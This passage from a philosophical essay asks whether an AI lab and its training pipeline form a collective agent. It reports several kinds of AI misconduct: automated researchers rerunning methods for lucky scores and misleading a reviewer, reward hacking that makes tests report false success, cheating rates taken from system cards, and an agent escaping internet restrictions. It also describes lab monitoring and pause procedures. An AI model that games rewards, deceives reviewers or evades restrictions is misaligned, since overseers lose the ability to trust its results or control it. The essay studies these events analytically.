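| Throughput, SmolLM3 | Speed of training | Continuously | Replacement of the data-feeding program |
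| Uncorrected terminal-task score, K2-Horizon | Passes, including 24 in which the model cheated | When someone examines the passes | Whatever people decide while relying on it |
| The published guide to SmolLM3 | The team's past decisions and mistakes | When its authors edit it | Other teams' runs, and perhaps Hugging Face's next one |

The first three qualify easily. The uncorrected score is also a representational state, although a partly false one, just as a pilot's belief about airspeed is still a belief when the instrument is faulty. A score would not qualify if it had no effect. If a team calculated a corrected score, filed it and kept planning around the old one, the corrected score would be accurate but would not be part of what the system takes to be true.

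It is unclear whether the guide counts as a state that guides the system. It was first published in October 2025 but includes a list of recommended models compiled in early 2026, so it has been updated since. If Hugging Face's engineers consult it before their next run, it works like the booklet of speed cards. If only outsiders read it, it is just a report about the system.

Public accounts of this kind are also likely to make the path from symptom to diagnosis look straighter than it was. Hugging Face observes that published research shows only what worked, with some rosy hindsight, and its own guide deliberately arranges events into a story. Hutchins could play back recordings of what the navigators had said to one another, but few outsiders have anything similar for the days when a lab decides to abandon a training run.

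### What people do with the numbers

Engdahl (2025), in *Pixels and Weights*, reports fieldwork and interviews in laboratories that build computer vision systems. Much of the daily work there is what Engdahl calls pipeline welding, joining separate computational components until they operate together as a model. The resulting models are opaque even to the scientists who built them, and they become meaningful as colleagues work out together what a model is doing.

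People usually discuss what a training curve means before they change a setting, and the files don't show this step. Two teams might read the same curve differently, so the representation that guides the next run is the team's interpretation of the curve. K2-Horizon's monitoring program is an exception, because its rule fixed in advance what counted as a spike.

Engdahl also studied how researchers build a benchmark, and found that its standards depended on a good deal of less visible work to keep the participants aligned. The sociologist Bruno Latour makes a related criticism of Hutchins in the same symposium as Keller and Bazerman. Hutchins sometimes writes as if navigators compared a chart with the world itself, but Latour argues that some of the landmarks are there because of the map, put up by the same body of engineers and cartographers that made it. Benchmarks resemble those landmarks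 because AI researchers build both the models and many of the tests. A score therefore shows how well a model does at something researchers agreed to measure. This is still a fact about the model, but a narrower one than "the model is good at programming".

Information can also fail to enter the system when the people who have it don't work directly on development. *Who and What Drives Algorithm Development* (Sappington and a collaborator, 2018) describes a start-up that in 2014 and 2015 was developing software to find signs of disease in medical scans. The company wanted to serve radiologists but treated their expertise as "domain knowledge" and kept them as consultants, outside the core work on the algorithm. It did not consider social scientists useful.

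In one meeting, an insurer offered the start-up a huge set of data, and its representative said that the insurer never audited a medical practice twice in the same year. Sappington, the start-up's senior data scientist, had worked at a practice that the insurer had audited twice in one year, and told him so. Without that coincidence, the start-up couldn't have known that the claim was false. The organisation represents a fact that one employee knows only if that fact has some way to affect decisions.

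Research also differs from navigation in that a lab changes its methods as it goes, while a ship's crew follows a routine that took centuries to develop. Latour thinks Hutchins should have dealt with the objection that applying routine knowledge is very different from producing new knowledge. He answers it himself by saying that historians and sociologists of science have found the same pattern among discoverers as Hutchins found among sailors, and he concludes that "Laboratories think". Nancy Nersessian's studies of biomedical engineering laboratories support the comparison more cautiously. She treats the researchers and the devices they build as a distributed cognitive system that keeps developing during the research. SmolLM3's restart fits her description well, since the team repaired its instrument in the middle of using it.

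### Whether anyone but the people knows anything

Latour's slogan goes further than the evidence requires. The philosopher of science Ronald Giere accepts that much of science is distributed cognition but denies that this makes the whole system a knower. His *Distributed Cognition as Human Centered although not Human Bound* argues that scientific cognition extends beyond human beings but remains centred on them.

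One of Giere's examples is the Hubble Space Telescope. Its images depend on detectors, computers in orbit and on the ground, relay satellites and a large team, and each stage alters the signal slightly. No person or group could produce the images without the equipment. Giere is willing to call all of this one cognitive system, but he rejects the step from saying that the system produces knowledge to saying that it knows things. He argues that we can explain how the images come about while reserving knowledge and agency for the people involved. In his view, saying that the telescope and its staff together know the age of a galaxy, or have a mind, would add nothing to the explanation. He thinks the facts alone don't settle this, and that the choice depends on which way of talking gives the better theory of science.

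The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina reached a different conclusion in *Epistemic Cultures* (1999), which compares high-energy physics with molecular biology. She argues that the individual researcher is still the knower in molecular biology, but that the experiment itself has taken over that role in high-energy physics. Giere replies that both fields use distributed cognition and that people can remain the only knowers in both.

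Knorr Cetina's position is most plausible where a project is too large for any one person to grasp. Hugging Face estimates, however, that two or three people could now pretrain a model comparable to Llama 3, Meta's 2024 family of models. In a team of that size, one engineer could know about the disappointing scores, the shared seed and the reason for the restart, leaving no further knowledge of the episode to attribute to the system. A commercial lab with hundreds of specialists, each familiar with one part of the pipeline, would be closer to the physics experiments Knorr Cetina describes.

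One could agree with Giere that a lab-pipeline system knows nothing and still make the more modest claim that its test results are representational states. List and Pettit's standard requires states that function as beliefs, but not consciousness or knowledge in any richer sense. Giere would reply that these states guide the actions of people, who are the real agents. The SmolLM3 case gives no reason to disagree, since people noticed the problem, found the cause and decided to begin again.

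A better challenge to him would be a state that guides the system while no person holds the corresponding belief. K2-Horizon's monitoring program had such a state, since it could restart the run before any engineer knew there had been a spike. But its rule is about as simple as a thermostat's, so it adds little to the case that the system itself knows anything. The SmolLM3 diagnosis was complex enough, but the people involved held that belief themselves.

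The harder case for Giere is a complex state that no person holds. One example is the set of principles that the AI agent in *ParetoRSI-Gym* used to choose training data. These principles changed with test scores and determined what the next model learned from, and no human needed to read them. But they may well belong to the AI agent that wrote them, not to any larger system that includes the researchers.

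## Deciding which people, machines and records are parts of the system

Whether the AI agent's principles for choosing data belong to a larger system depends on what counts as part of that system. The simplest rule, counting everything that contributes to the result, would decide whether the system is an agent before anyone had looked at the lab. K2-Horizon could not exist without the people who wrote the web pages in its training text, the models that wrote trillions more tokens, or the company that made its processors. The rule would include all of them, along with the cloud provider and the power station. Nothing that large has a common procedure for making decisions, so it could hardly be an agent.

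A rule that counted only people as parts would settle the question just as quickly, with the verdict that people are acting jointly and using tools. A better test has to name an activity, because something can be part of one activity and not of another. A lab's payroll office is part of the company but doesn't help decide what goes into the next training run. For the lab-pipeline system, the relevant activity is the work of both loops, which consists of training a model, reading the results and changing the conditions for the next run.

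### The notebook and the telephone directory

Philosophers have argued over a similar question about individual people. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) ask where the mind stops, and deny that it has to be at the skull. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about a second in the imagination but only about three tenths of a second on the screen, including the time to choose the button. Players often turn shapes on the screen to find out whether they fit. Clark and Chalmers argue that we would not hesitate to call this process part of someone's thinking if it happened in their head, so we should say the same when it happens on a screen.

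Clark and Chalmers's best-known case is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. He wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, looks up the address in his notebook, and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls the address and walks there too. They hold that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she thought about it. They reject the view that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook, because every explanation of his behaviour would then need an extra step about the notebook. They find that step as pointless as explaining Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory.

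Four features make Otto's case a clear one for them:

- he rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant;
- he can get at the information easily;
- he accepts it automatically when he finds it;
- he consciously accepted it at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

They are unsure whether the last feature is necessary.

Some automated AI researchers now rely on a file much as Otto relies on his notebook. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes automated researchers that run on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8. Each one repeatedly proposes and tests a way to train a fault, such as deception or flattery, out of a smaller model. Every attempt begins in a fresh session, so the automated researcher relies on a file that lists what it has already tried and how each attempt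 scored. The file has the first three features of Otto's notebook. The fourth is doubtful, because nobody knows whether an AI model consciously accepts anything.

The main objection to Clark and Chalmers is that their conditions let in too much. Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, points out that Otto can also call directory assistance. The operator is always available and easy to reach, and Otto accepts whatever number the operator gives him. By the first three conditions, Otto already believes the telephone number of everyone in the directory, which is absurd. The fourth condition, conscious acceptance, rules this out because Otto has never thought about most of those numbers. But conscious acceptance happens inside Otto's head, so requiring it restores the special status of the head that Clark and Chalmers wanted to remove. Rupert thinks this makes it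 more natural to say that Otto's mind uses a notebook. He prefers the hypothesis of embedded cognition, according to which thinking depends heavily on outside things without including them.

Rupert sets group minds aside, but in a footnote he asks whether anyone would attribute beliefs to a corporate body just because one of its members could look something up. A lab's engineers can search the web, but the lab does not believe everything on it. Conscious acceptance can't be used to distinguish what the lab believes from what its engineers can look up because, as Rupert says, there is no plausible theory of consciousness for corporate bodies.

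A lab can adopt a result through its own procedures, and this can substitute for conscious acceptance, though neither side of the debate discusses it. Hugging Face's engineers did this when they found the shared seed and wrote the correction into SmolLM3's code. Adopting a result in this way distinguishes what the lab has accepted from what somebody there could look up. There is therefore a much stronger case for counting an experiment log that the team reviews before each run as part of the system than for counting the internet.

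Both sides exclude more distant contributors. Rupert observes that a historian needs to know about the German economy in the 1920s to understand Germany's invasion of Poland, but that this economy was not part of the invasion. Clark and Chalmers likewise count only things that play an active role in the present, and leave out those at the far end of a long causal chain. So the people who wrote the training text are not parts of the system. One might have to mention them to explain why a model writes as it does, but they take no part in training it.

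### Whether inner and outer processes obey the same laws

Rupert also objects that memory inside the head and storage outside it work differently. As *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* summarises the argument, old memories can get in the way of new ones, and people remember information better if they produced it themselves. Notebooks show neither effect. For example, writing a new address on one page does not blur the address on another. If the two kinds of storage follow different causal laws, a science that groups them together can explain little about the group as a whole.

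The article replies that an AI system is not a passive store like a notebook, because people's feedback keeps reshaping it and its output influences what they do. This is true, but it doesn't answer Rupert's objection, which is about the laws a process follows. An active process may still follow quite different laws from human memory.

A better reply, for some parts of a lab, is that neural networks do show interference. Training a model on new material can damage its existing abilities, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. Chen and colleagues had to guard against this by rejecting any method that significantly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. By Rupert's standard, a model in training resembles human memory more than an experiment log does, although the log is much more like Otto's notebook.

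The objection is also weaker for organisations in general, because they have no inner memory to serve as the standard. Rupert can compare Otto's notebook with Otto's brain, but a lab's memory has always consisted of people, files and software, which each work differently. List and Pettit ask whether a state tracks how things are and guides action, and a log can do both without forgetting the way humans do. Rupert could answer that psychologists can't learn how memory works from such a broad category. That seems right, but we don't need a general science of memory to find out whether a lab acts on a record.

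### Criteria for groups of people and AI

Clark, Chalmers and Rupert were writing mainly about single people. *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* deals with groups that include AI, and treats "cognitive bloat" as a serious objection. The objection is that under a loose enough standard, any source of information would count as part of the mind. Its example is a scholar who checks facts on Google and Wikipedia while writing a paper. If contributing to her thinking were enough, her mind would temporarily include those sites' servers. The article's introduction mentions four criteria for preventing this but lists only three.

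Goal alignment means that the parts of the system share one set of goals. The article also requires the AI to act consistently with society's ethical norms and long-term human interests. This requirement confuses whether something is an agent with whether it is a good one, since a gang that used AI to plan burglaries could meet List and Pettit's conditions. The article also holds that AI has no psychological states of its own, so an AI can share a goal only by working in a way that serves that goal, as a reliable power supply also does.

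Under functional complementarity, the parts of a system contribute different abilities and together achieve what none could alone. A research team does this with its optimizer, but also with its chip supplier. A complaint noted in the article is that this criterion sets no definite boundary.

The third criterion, stable interactivity, requires the parts to stay reliably connected and keep adjusting to one another when conditions change. It is the most useful of the three, but the article doesn't specify how many breakdowns between people and AI a system can have before it stops being integrated, though it says they are common. K2-Horizon's many restarts could be evidence that the system is fragile or that it recovers well from errors, and the article lists error recovery among the things that keep interaction stable.

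To exclude the scholar's search engine from the system, the article adds a distinction between constitutive contributions, which make something part of the system, and instrumental ones, which only help it. In the main text, a component is constitutive if it is inseparable from the system's computational architecture and indispensable to its information processing. A note instead describes a constitutive contributor as one that takes part in constructing meaning within shared norms, while something like a calculator gives only auxiliary support.

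The two versions give different answers about the optimizer. It is indispensable, because no lab could train a large model without one. But it constructs no meaning and is not answerable to any norms, so by the note's standard it is no more a part of the system than a calculator is. The main text's version has two problems. Electricity is indispensable to the computers too, and hardly anything in a lab is inseparable from the rest. Engineers can replace one optimizer with another in an afternoon, and Pettit expects a group agent to survive that kind of replacement. It would make more sense to ask whether a component's job is indispensable than whether the component itself is.

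The article is also inconsistent about its main example, medical diagnosis. It concludes that people and AI form a collective agent only when continuous two-way feedback joins their processes. One passage says that AI in medical diagnosis lacks this deeper integration, but another presents radiologists and AI as a success because the radiologists learn the AI's patterns of error and the AI improves through feedback. The second arrangement may be more integrated than the first. If so, the relevant criterion is whether each side changes in response to the other, which can be tested more exactly than deeper integration.

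### Changing the part and changing the whole

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver asked what distinguishes a working part of a mechanism from something that merely affects it. His test, mutual manipulability, requires that changing what the part does would change what the whole does, and vice versa.

Hutchins's ship shows why the test has to check for effects in both directions. If an operator at the side of the ship misreads a bearing, the plotted position moves, and if the navigator wants a position every minute instead of every three, the operator has to take sightings more often. The operator is therefore part of the mechanism that finds the ship's position. Moving a lighthouse would also shift the plotted position, but finding the ship's position doesn't affect the lighthouse, so it isn't part of the mechanism.

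Chen and colleagues happened to carry out half of this test. Their automated researchers worked in teams of five and posted every result to a shared forum, which served as the team's experiment log. Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score it closed. When the teams were trying to reduce flattery, removing the forum lowered that figure from 23.3% to 17.1%. In a separate comparison, removing a shared survey of earlier research lowered it from 29.4% to 20.7%. Removing internet access made no detectable difference. There was only one run of each kind, so the differences could be partly luck.

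The forum changes whenever a team member posts a result, and the automated researchers can add entries to the survey as they work. Both records therefore pass the other half of the test too, while the internet fails the half that Chen and colleagues tested. This result matches the verdict on the telephone directory, but it rests on measurement rather than intuition about what counts as a belief.

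A serious weakness of mutual manipulability, however, is that it can't distinguish a part of the system from the thing the system is working on. A sculptor's block of marble passes the test, because if a piece breaks off unexpectedly, the sculptor changes the design, and if the sculptor changes the design, the marble changes too. Craver avoids the problem by applying the test only to things already inside the mechanism, but anyone trying to find the boundary doesn't yet know which things those are.

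### Five cases

None of these tests was designed for a training pipeline, so the verdicts below extend them to a new kind of case. The verdicts cover the optimizer, the experiment log, a contract labeller (someone a lab pays to compare or grade a model's answers), the chip supplier and the model in training.

| | Clark and Chalmers's conditions | Criteria for hybrid groups | Mutual manipulability |
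|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | Poor fit: it does much more processing than storing | Complementary and stable, but serves the team's goals only as well as the loss expresses them | Passes |
| Experiment log | Passes if the team consults and trusts it | Complementary and stable, with no goals to align | Passes while it is in use |
| Contract labeller | Depends on whether the lab still consults the labeller | Complementary; stability depends on the contract | Passes while the work continues |
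| Chip supplier | Fails | Complementary and often stable, but pursues its own business | Fails for most decisions about training |
| Model in training | Fails: people cannot easily read what its parameters store | Complementary; aligning it is often the purpose of the training | Passes, as the marble does |

Whether a chip supplier counts as part of the system depends on the activity being considered. Here, that activity is deciding how to train a model and training it. The supplier doesn't count, because nothing changed at the company that made the processors when the K2 team replaced the instruction-heavy data mixture with the web-heavy one. This is so even though training would eventually stop without deliveries, and a very large order might lead the supplier to build another factory, which would make each dependent on the other. The processors do count, because they carry out the optimizer's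 calculations and do different work when the team changes the settings.

The labeller's position depends on the working arrangements, which can differ between people with the same job title and pay. Someone who graded a batch of answers last year and has heard nothing since is in the same position as the people who wrote the training text. The grades may still guide training, but they are now part of the lab's records. Someone who grades each new checkpoint, reports that the instructions don't cover a certain kind of answer and receives revised instructions is taking part in the slow loop.

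### Tools, components and members

The parts inside the boundary can have three different roles. No established account divides an AI lab in this way, although the idea of a member comes from Pettit's work.

- A **tool** helps someone in the system to do something, but the system keeps none of its own beliefs or goals in it. A text editor is an example.
- A **component** holds or transforms the states that the system acts on, and changes in response to what the rest of the system does. It need not understand anything.
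- A **member** is an agent that knows its role and goes along with it, as Pettit requires.

The log is a component only when the team relies on it. A long-term labeller who knows what the work is for can be a member. But many labellers work through subcontractors, and one who doesn't know which lab will use the grades, or for what, is hardly going along with the lab's plans. Such a labeller seems to be a component of the system but not a member, though it is uncomfortable to describe a person that way.

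The optimizer is the most disputed case. It can be a part of the system rather than a tool, even though it doesn't set its own objective, provided that the people who do are also in the system. An animal's eyes are likewise parts of the animal, although they don't determine what it looks for.

That reply answers an objection but doesn't show that the optimizer is more than a tool, since a hammer also gets its purpose from the person holding it. The case for treating the optimizer as more than a tool rests on what it does between human decisions. AdamW keeps running averages of recent gradients, which reflect how training has been going, and uses them to guide the next step. The K2 team did not review those steps one by one, and the results helped determine what the team did next. A hammer keeps no comparable record of the work and does not influence what the carpenter does next in this way.

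Rupert could accept all this and still say that the researchers' thinking is embedded in a complicated piece of equipment. His argument relies on the conservative principle that we should keep the more familiar description if both explain the facts equally well. If the whole system turns out to be an agent, the optimizer is one of its components, but if only the researchers are agents, the optimizer is their tool, even though the software works the same way in both cases.

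### When the product joins the staff

In many cases, the model in training is more than an object that the rest of the system works on, because it also helps produce its own training data. Chen and colleagues examined 1,601 methods that their automated researchers proposed, and 74% of them built training material from the output of the model they were trying to improve. But the model influenced the choice of method only through its outputs and scores, so it was at most a component.

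Finished models play a larger part in making their successors. In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct ten faults in an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not invent new training methods. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best one used only about 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65% in simulated conversations designed to bring out the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. These scores don't measure the model's conduct in general.

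In Chen and colleagues' main experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 did several of the jobs involved in producing another model. It proposed the methods, checked the code for breaches of the rules, and reviewed the records of attempts that looked like cheating. Customers elsewhere were presumably using the same model for unrelated work. The part of the lab is therefore a running copy with a particular job, a memory file and permission to use certain machines, rather than Claude Opus 4.8 as a set of parameters. Five automated researchers with identical parameters are five parts of the team, much as five employees with the same training would be.

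It is harder to say whether these copies are members. Each receives a briefing on the fault, the benchmarks and the rules, so in some sense it has information about its role. It also seems able to depart from that role, which a true component like the optimizer cannot do. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the automated researcher reran the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer about a plan that broke the rules.

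The cheating is some evidence that these agents are members. An agent can knowingly go along with a role only if it is able to do otherwise, and these agents worked out how to do so and described their plans in a way that hid it. On List and Pettit's functional view of agency, an AI that keeps to its assignment in most cases, while able to recognise and pursue alternatives, might count as acquiescing. Philosophers who think that intention requires consciousness or real commitment would disagree. A model that only grades the answers it receives is a much weaker candidate for membership and can reasonably be called a component.

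The experiments also help to show which people are parts of the system. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety, then ran the automated researchers 30 times with one of those ideas as a starting point and 30 times without any. Both sets of runs reached similar scores, so the people who suggested ideas made no measurable difference on this task. The people who chose the faults and the benchmarks did make a difference, because without a benchmark the automated researchers would have had nothing to improve.

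### Replacing the staff

At large labs, AI already does a substantial share of the work that used to define a researcher's job. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day its human researchers worked. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures how agents are speeding up the company's research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded in 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models.

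These figures measure how much work the agents do, not how much they decide. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. A lab could have AI write nearly all its code while people still made every important decision. Letting AI make a few decisions about what to train next would change the system more, even if people kept most of the routine work.

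On Pettit's account, a group agent can survive the replacement of most of its original staff if the pattern of its beliefs, goals and actions continues. In a lab, some of that pattern is in software, such as SmolLM3's corrected code, and some is mainly in people, such as a shared sense of when a loss curve looks wrong. If the new staff, human or AI, read the same curves differently and no procedure corrects them, the lab loses some of what made it the same agent, even though it keeps its name and files.

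One could check this by giving the new staff the evidence from an old decision, such as the K2 team's choice to follow an extrapolation instead of direct results. If they weighed it as the K2 team did, or could explain from the records why they weighed it differently, that would suggest continuity. If they followed the direct results without noticing that the lab had done otherwise, they would look more like a new agent using an old one's equipment.

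A person who accepts a job at a lab becomes a member, but an AI system that replaces a person may become only a component, so the lab could go on making decisions in the same way while its membership shrank. If the last person left and the AI systems were not members, the lab would no longer be a group agent in Pettit's sense, though it might still be an agent. List regards a group agent as an AI system with social hardware, so on his view the lab could keep its beliefs and goals while moving them from people to machines. Under the definition in *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency*, the lab would stop being a hybrid well before the last person left, because a hybrid requires people to keep control of the system's goals.

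Copying also raises a problem that ordinary companies rarely face. Half of a lab's staff could leave with copies of its code, logs, checkpoints and AI researchers, and both halves could carry on from the same point with equally good claims to be the original lab. They could not both be the same agent as the original, because they would soon be training different models and might disagree about the results. So continuity of records and procedures is not enough to make a later system the same agent as an earlier one, even if it is enough for most practical purposes when there is only one successor.

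## Finding goals that belong to the system

To be an agent, a lab and its training pipeline would need goals as well as states that track how training is going. An observer can recognise the goal of Pettit's bottle-lifting robot because the robot acts when a bottle has fallen but not when it is standing. More generally, a condition is a goal of a system if the system registers when the condition fails and then acts to restore it.

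This correction test excludes many effects that a system reliably produces. Training a large model heats the building, for example, but if the building stayed cool, nobody at the lab would try to warm it. The test also requires some flexibility. A lab that wants its model to program well should respond to a poor score by adding data in one case and fixing a bug in another.

Neither Pettit nor List has applied the test to an AI lab. Four things in a lab look like goals: the loss or reward in the code, a published description of how the model should behave, the criteria for release, and the intentions of the people in charge. A lab could have goals of its own even if outsiders never agree whether it ultimately serves profit, prestige or public safety.

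### The reward in the code

The loss and the reward are the obvious candidates, because people have specified them precisely enough for a computer to use. They pass the test within a single training run, because the optimizer keeps correcting the model towards a lower loss or a higher reward without anyone's help.

The reward no longer qualifies once the slow loop is included, because people in that loop replace rewards that produce the wrong behaviour. Suppose a model attempts a programming task four times and earns a reward of 1 whenever its code passes the tests. One attempt solves the problem, another makes the test program stop early and report success, and two fail. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The formula for comparing attempts within a group gives both the solution and the trick an A of +1, so the optimizer makes both more likely.

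The researchers then notice the trick and change the reward so that the trick earns 0. For the same four attempts, A is now about 1.73 for the solution and about −0.58 for the trick, so the optimizer makes the trick less likely. The optimizer followed the same equation both times, and the correction came from the researchers, who changed the reward even though the model was earning it.

Engineers call such tricks reward hacking. A discussion in leanprover-community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) quotes a definition from the Claude 4 system card, Anthropic's published report on the model's tests. By that definition, a model hacks the reward when it earns a high score by following the letter of a task while defeating its purpose. If reward were the system's goal, reward hacking would not be a fault, because a model that earned the highest possible reward would have done everything anyone wanted.

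Later system cards allow readers to compare how often different models cheat. *Reward Hacking*, a page of notes on Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports how often that model and Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on impossible tasks. Some were programming tasks, and others involved operating a computer through its graphical interface.

| Task and prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
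|---|---|---|
| Programming, no instruction about cheating | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Programming, with an instruction not to cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Computer use, neutral prompt | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Computer use, with an instruction not to cheat | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview cheated less than Opus 4.6 in every condition, and the difference was larger when the prompt told the models not to cheat. In programming, its rate was almost half that of Opus 4.6 with the instruction, but only a sixth lower without it. The newer model may therefore have improved more at obeying the instruction than it lost the tendency to cheat. On the computer tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated more often with the instruction than without it.

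Anthropic ran these tests separately from the training environments. A lab that cared only about the training reward would have little reason to run them, because they are meant to detect behaviour that the reward might have missed. But the figures don't show that Anthropic reduced cheating by changing the reward, since a more capable model, or one trained on different data, might also cheat less.

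OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports, without giving figures, that the company is improving its reward models, which score a model's behaviour during training, to better detect and discourage unsafe behaviour. The company is also trying to reduce behaviour that exploits weaknesses in rewards and graders.

When a team finds that its model has been hacking the reward, it reclassifies earlier successes as failures. This suggests that a lab that then changes the reward is still pursuing the same goal, rather than swapping it for another. Someone who gives up chess for tennis doesn't decide that the chess games they won were losses. The K2 team reclassified test results in this way when it counted passes its model had got by cheating as failures, accepting a lower score to measure more accurately whether the model could do the tasks.

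### A published description of good behaviour

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how a model should behave, so they come closer than a reward does to stating what each lab wants. But a lab could publish such a document and ignore it when training its models.

An architect's plan and a surveyor's drawing of the finished house can look identical, but only the plan works as a goal, because the builder should change the house to match it. If the surveyor's drawing doesn't match the house, the surveyor should correct the drawing. Suppose a lab's specification forbids flattery and its new model flatters users. If the lab retrains the model, it is using the specification as a plan. If it deletes the rule because the model breaks it, the specification is only a description, and if it does nothing, the document has no effect on the model. A lab may also change a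 rule because it has come to think the rule was wrong, so a single amendment is weak evidence that the specification is only a description.

OpenAI made changes of this kind in the summer of 2026, after its AI systems exploited Hugging Face, the company that trained SmolLM3. OpenAI immediately stopped its research clusters from running frontier models on work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way of executing code, then decided separately for each type of work whether it could resume. It also applied its main alignment techniques at more stages of training and trained models to be more honest about their actions and limitations.

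OpenAI noticed a departure from how its models were supposed to behave and responded in several different ways, as the correction test requires. However, its account describes the standard only as behaving as intended and remaining responsive to human oversight, and doesn't mention the Model Spec. OpenAI may have been applying the standard in that document, but it could have responded the same way without publishing a specification. Showing that the document itself guides the lab would require a case where somebody compared a model's behaviour with a particular rule and changed the training because of the mismatch.

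### Criteria for release

Labs also set conditions that a model must meet before they release it or, in some cases, before they continue developing it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. If a model reaches the "High" threshold, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the associated risks before deploying it. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must also have adequate safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. In cybersecurity, for example, a model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

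In August 2026, OpenAI tested an unreleased model called Astra and concluded that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's agentic activity for risky actions. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards. Eleven days after its first announcement, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run was still on hold.

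This case passes the correction test more clearly than the earlier ones. OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023, so it did not invent the rule to justify the pause. OpenAI then found a possible shortfall in its evaluations and changed what it was doing, despite the drawbacks.

But release criteria cannot be a lab's only goals. A lab can satisfy a rule of the form "if the model is this dangerous, have these safeguards" by never training a dangerous model, or any model. OpenAI could have complied by abandoning Astra. It strengthened its safeguards instead, and by 11 September Siddiqui (2026) was writing about Astra's launch in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. OpenAI chose the slower and more expensive way to comply, which is evidence that it also had the goal of releasing the model.

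A release criterion may also set a limit without giving the lab a reason to do better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk as very low, but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. Anthropic still released the model. If the lab's goal were to minimize this risk, the increase should have prompted a correction, but no correction is needed if the goal is only to keep the risk below some level. Anthropic may also have tried to lower the risk and failed, or accepted the increase in exchange for a more capable model.

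Labs can change their criteria too. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists elements that these policies share, including conditions for halting development and a plan for updating the policy itself. A lab that fails to meet its own criteria could therefore weaken them. OpenAI did the opposite in August, when it announced that it needed an approach that went beyond its existing framework. So people at a lab can correct the framework, like the reward, in light of something else they care about. Whether a lab's criteria are consistent with one another is a separate problem.

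### The people in charge

Perhaps the system's goals are just what the lab's leaders want. List considers a similar view of companies, on which "Microsoft intends to increase profits" is shorthand for saying that its managers, board members or shareholders intend this. He rejects it because of his indispensability argument.

The view is quite plausible for some decisions at AI labs. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. So a rule that seems to belong to the organisation may depend on a few people's willingness to follow it.

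A leader's intention would become a goal of the system if the lab's procedures and other staff corrected departures from it without waiting for the leader. OpenAI's monitoring is a good example of how this could work. OpenAI says that detectors inspect the internal activity of its more capable models as they produce each token, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

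Under this procedure, staff pause work when in doubt. The chief executive need not know about the alarm, and the staff on duty need not agree about how much risk is acceptable. Software carries out part of the response and people carry out the rest, so the goal of preventing unauthorised access is built into the lab-pipeline system as a whole. The procedure is much more complex than K2-Horizon's automatic restarts. OpenAI estimates that monitoring also adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. But the procedure is evidence of a goal only if staff follow it, and OpenAI has not published how often they have paused work under it.

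### When labs stopped training

Two further decisions in 2026 are evidence that some goals in a lab rank above others. OpenAI made the first in September. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that an AI agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and using them with tools. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, and frontier training now runs without live internet access.

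In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. The decision did not follow an incident. Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and needed the delay mainly to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead.

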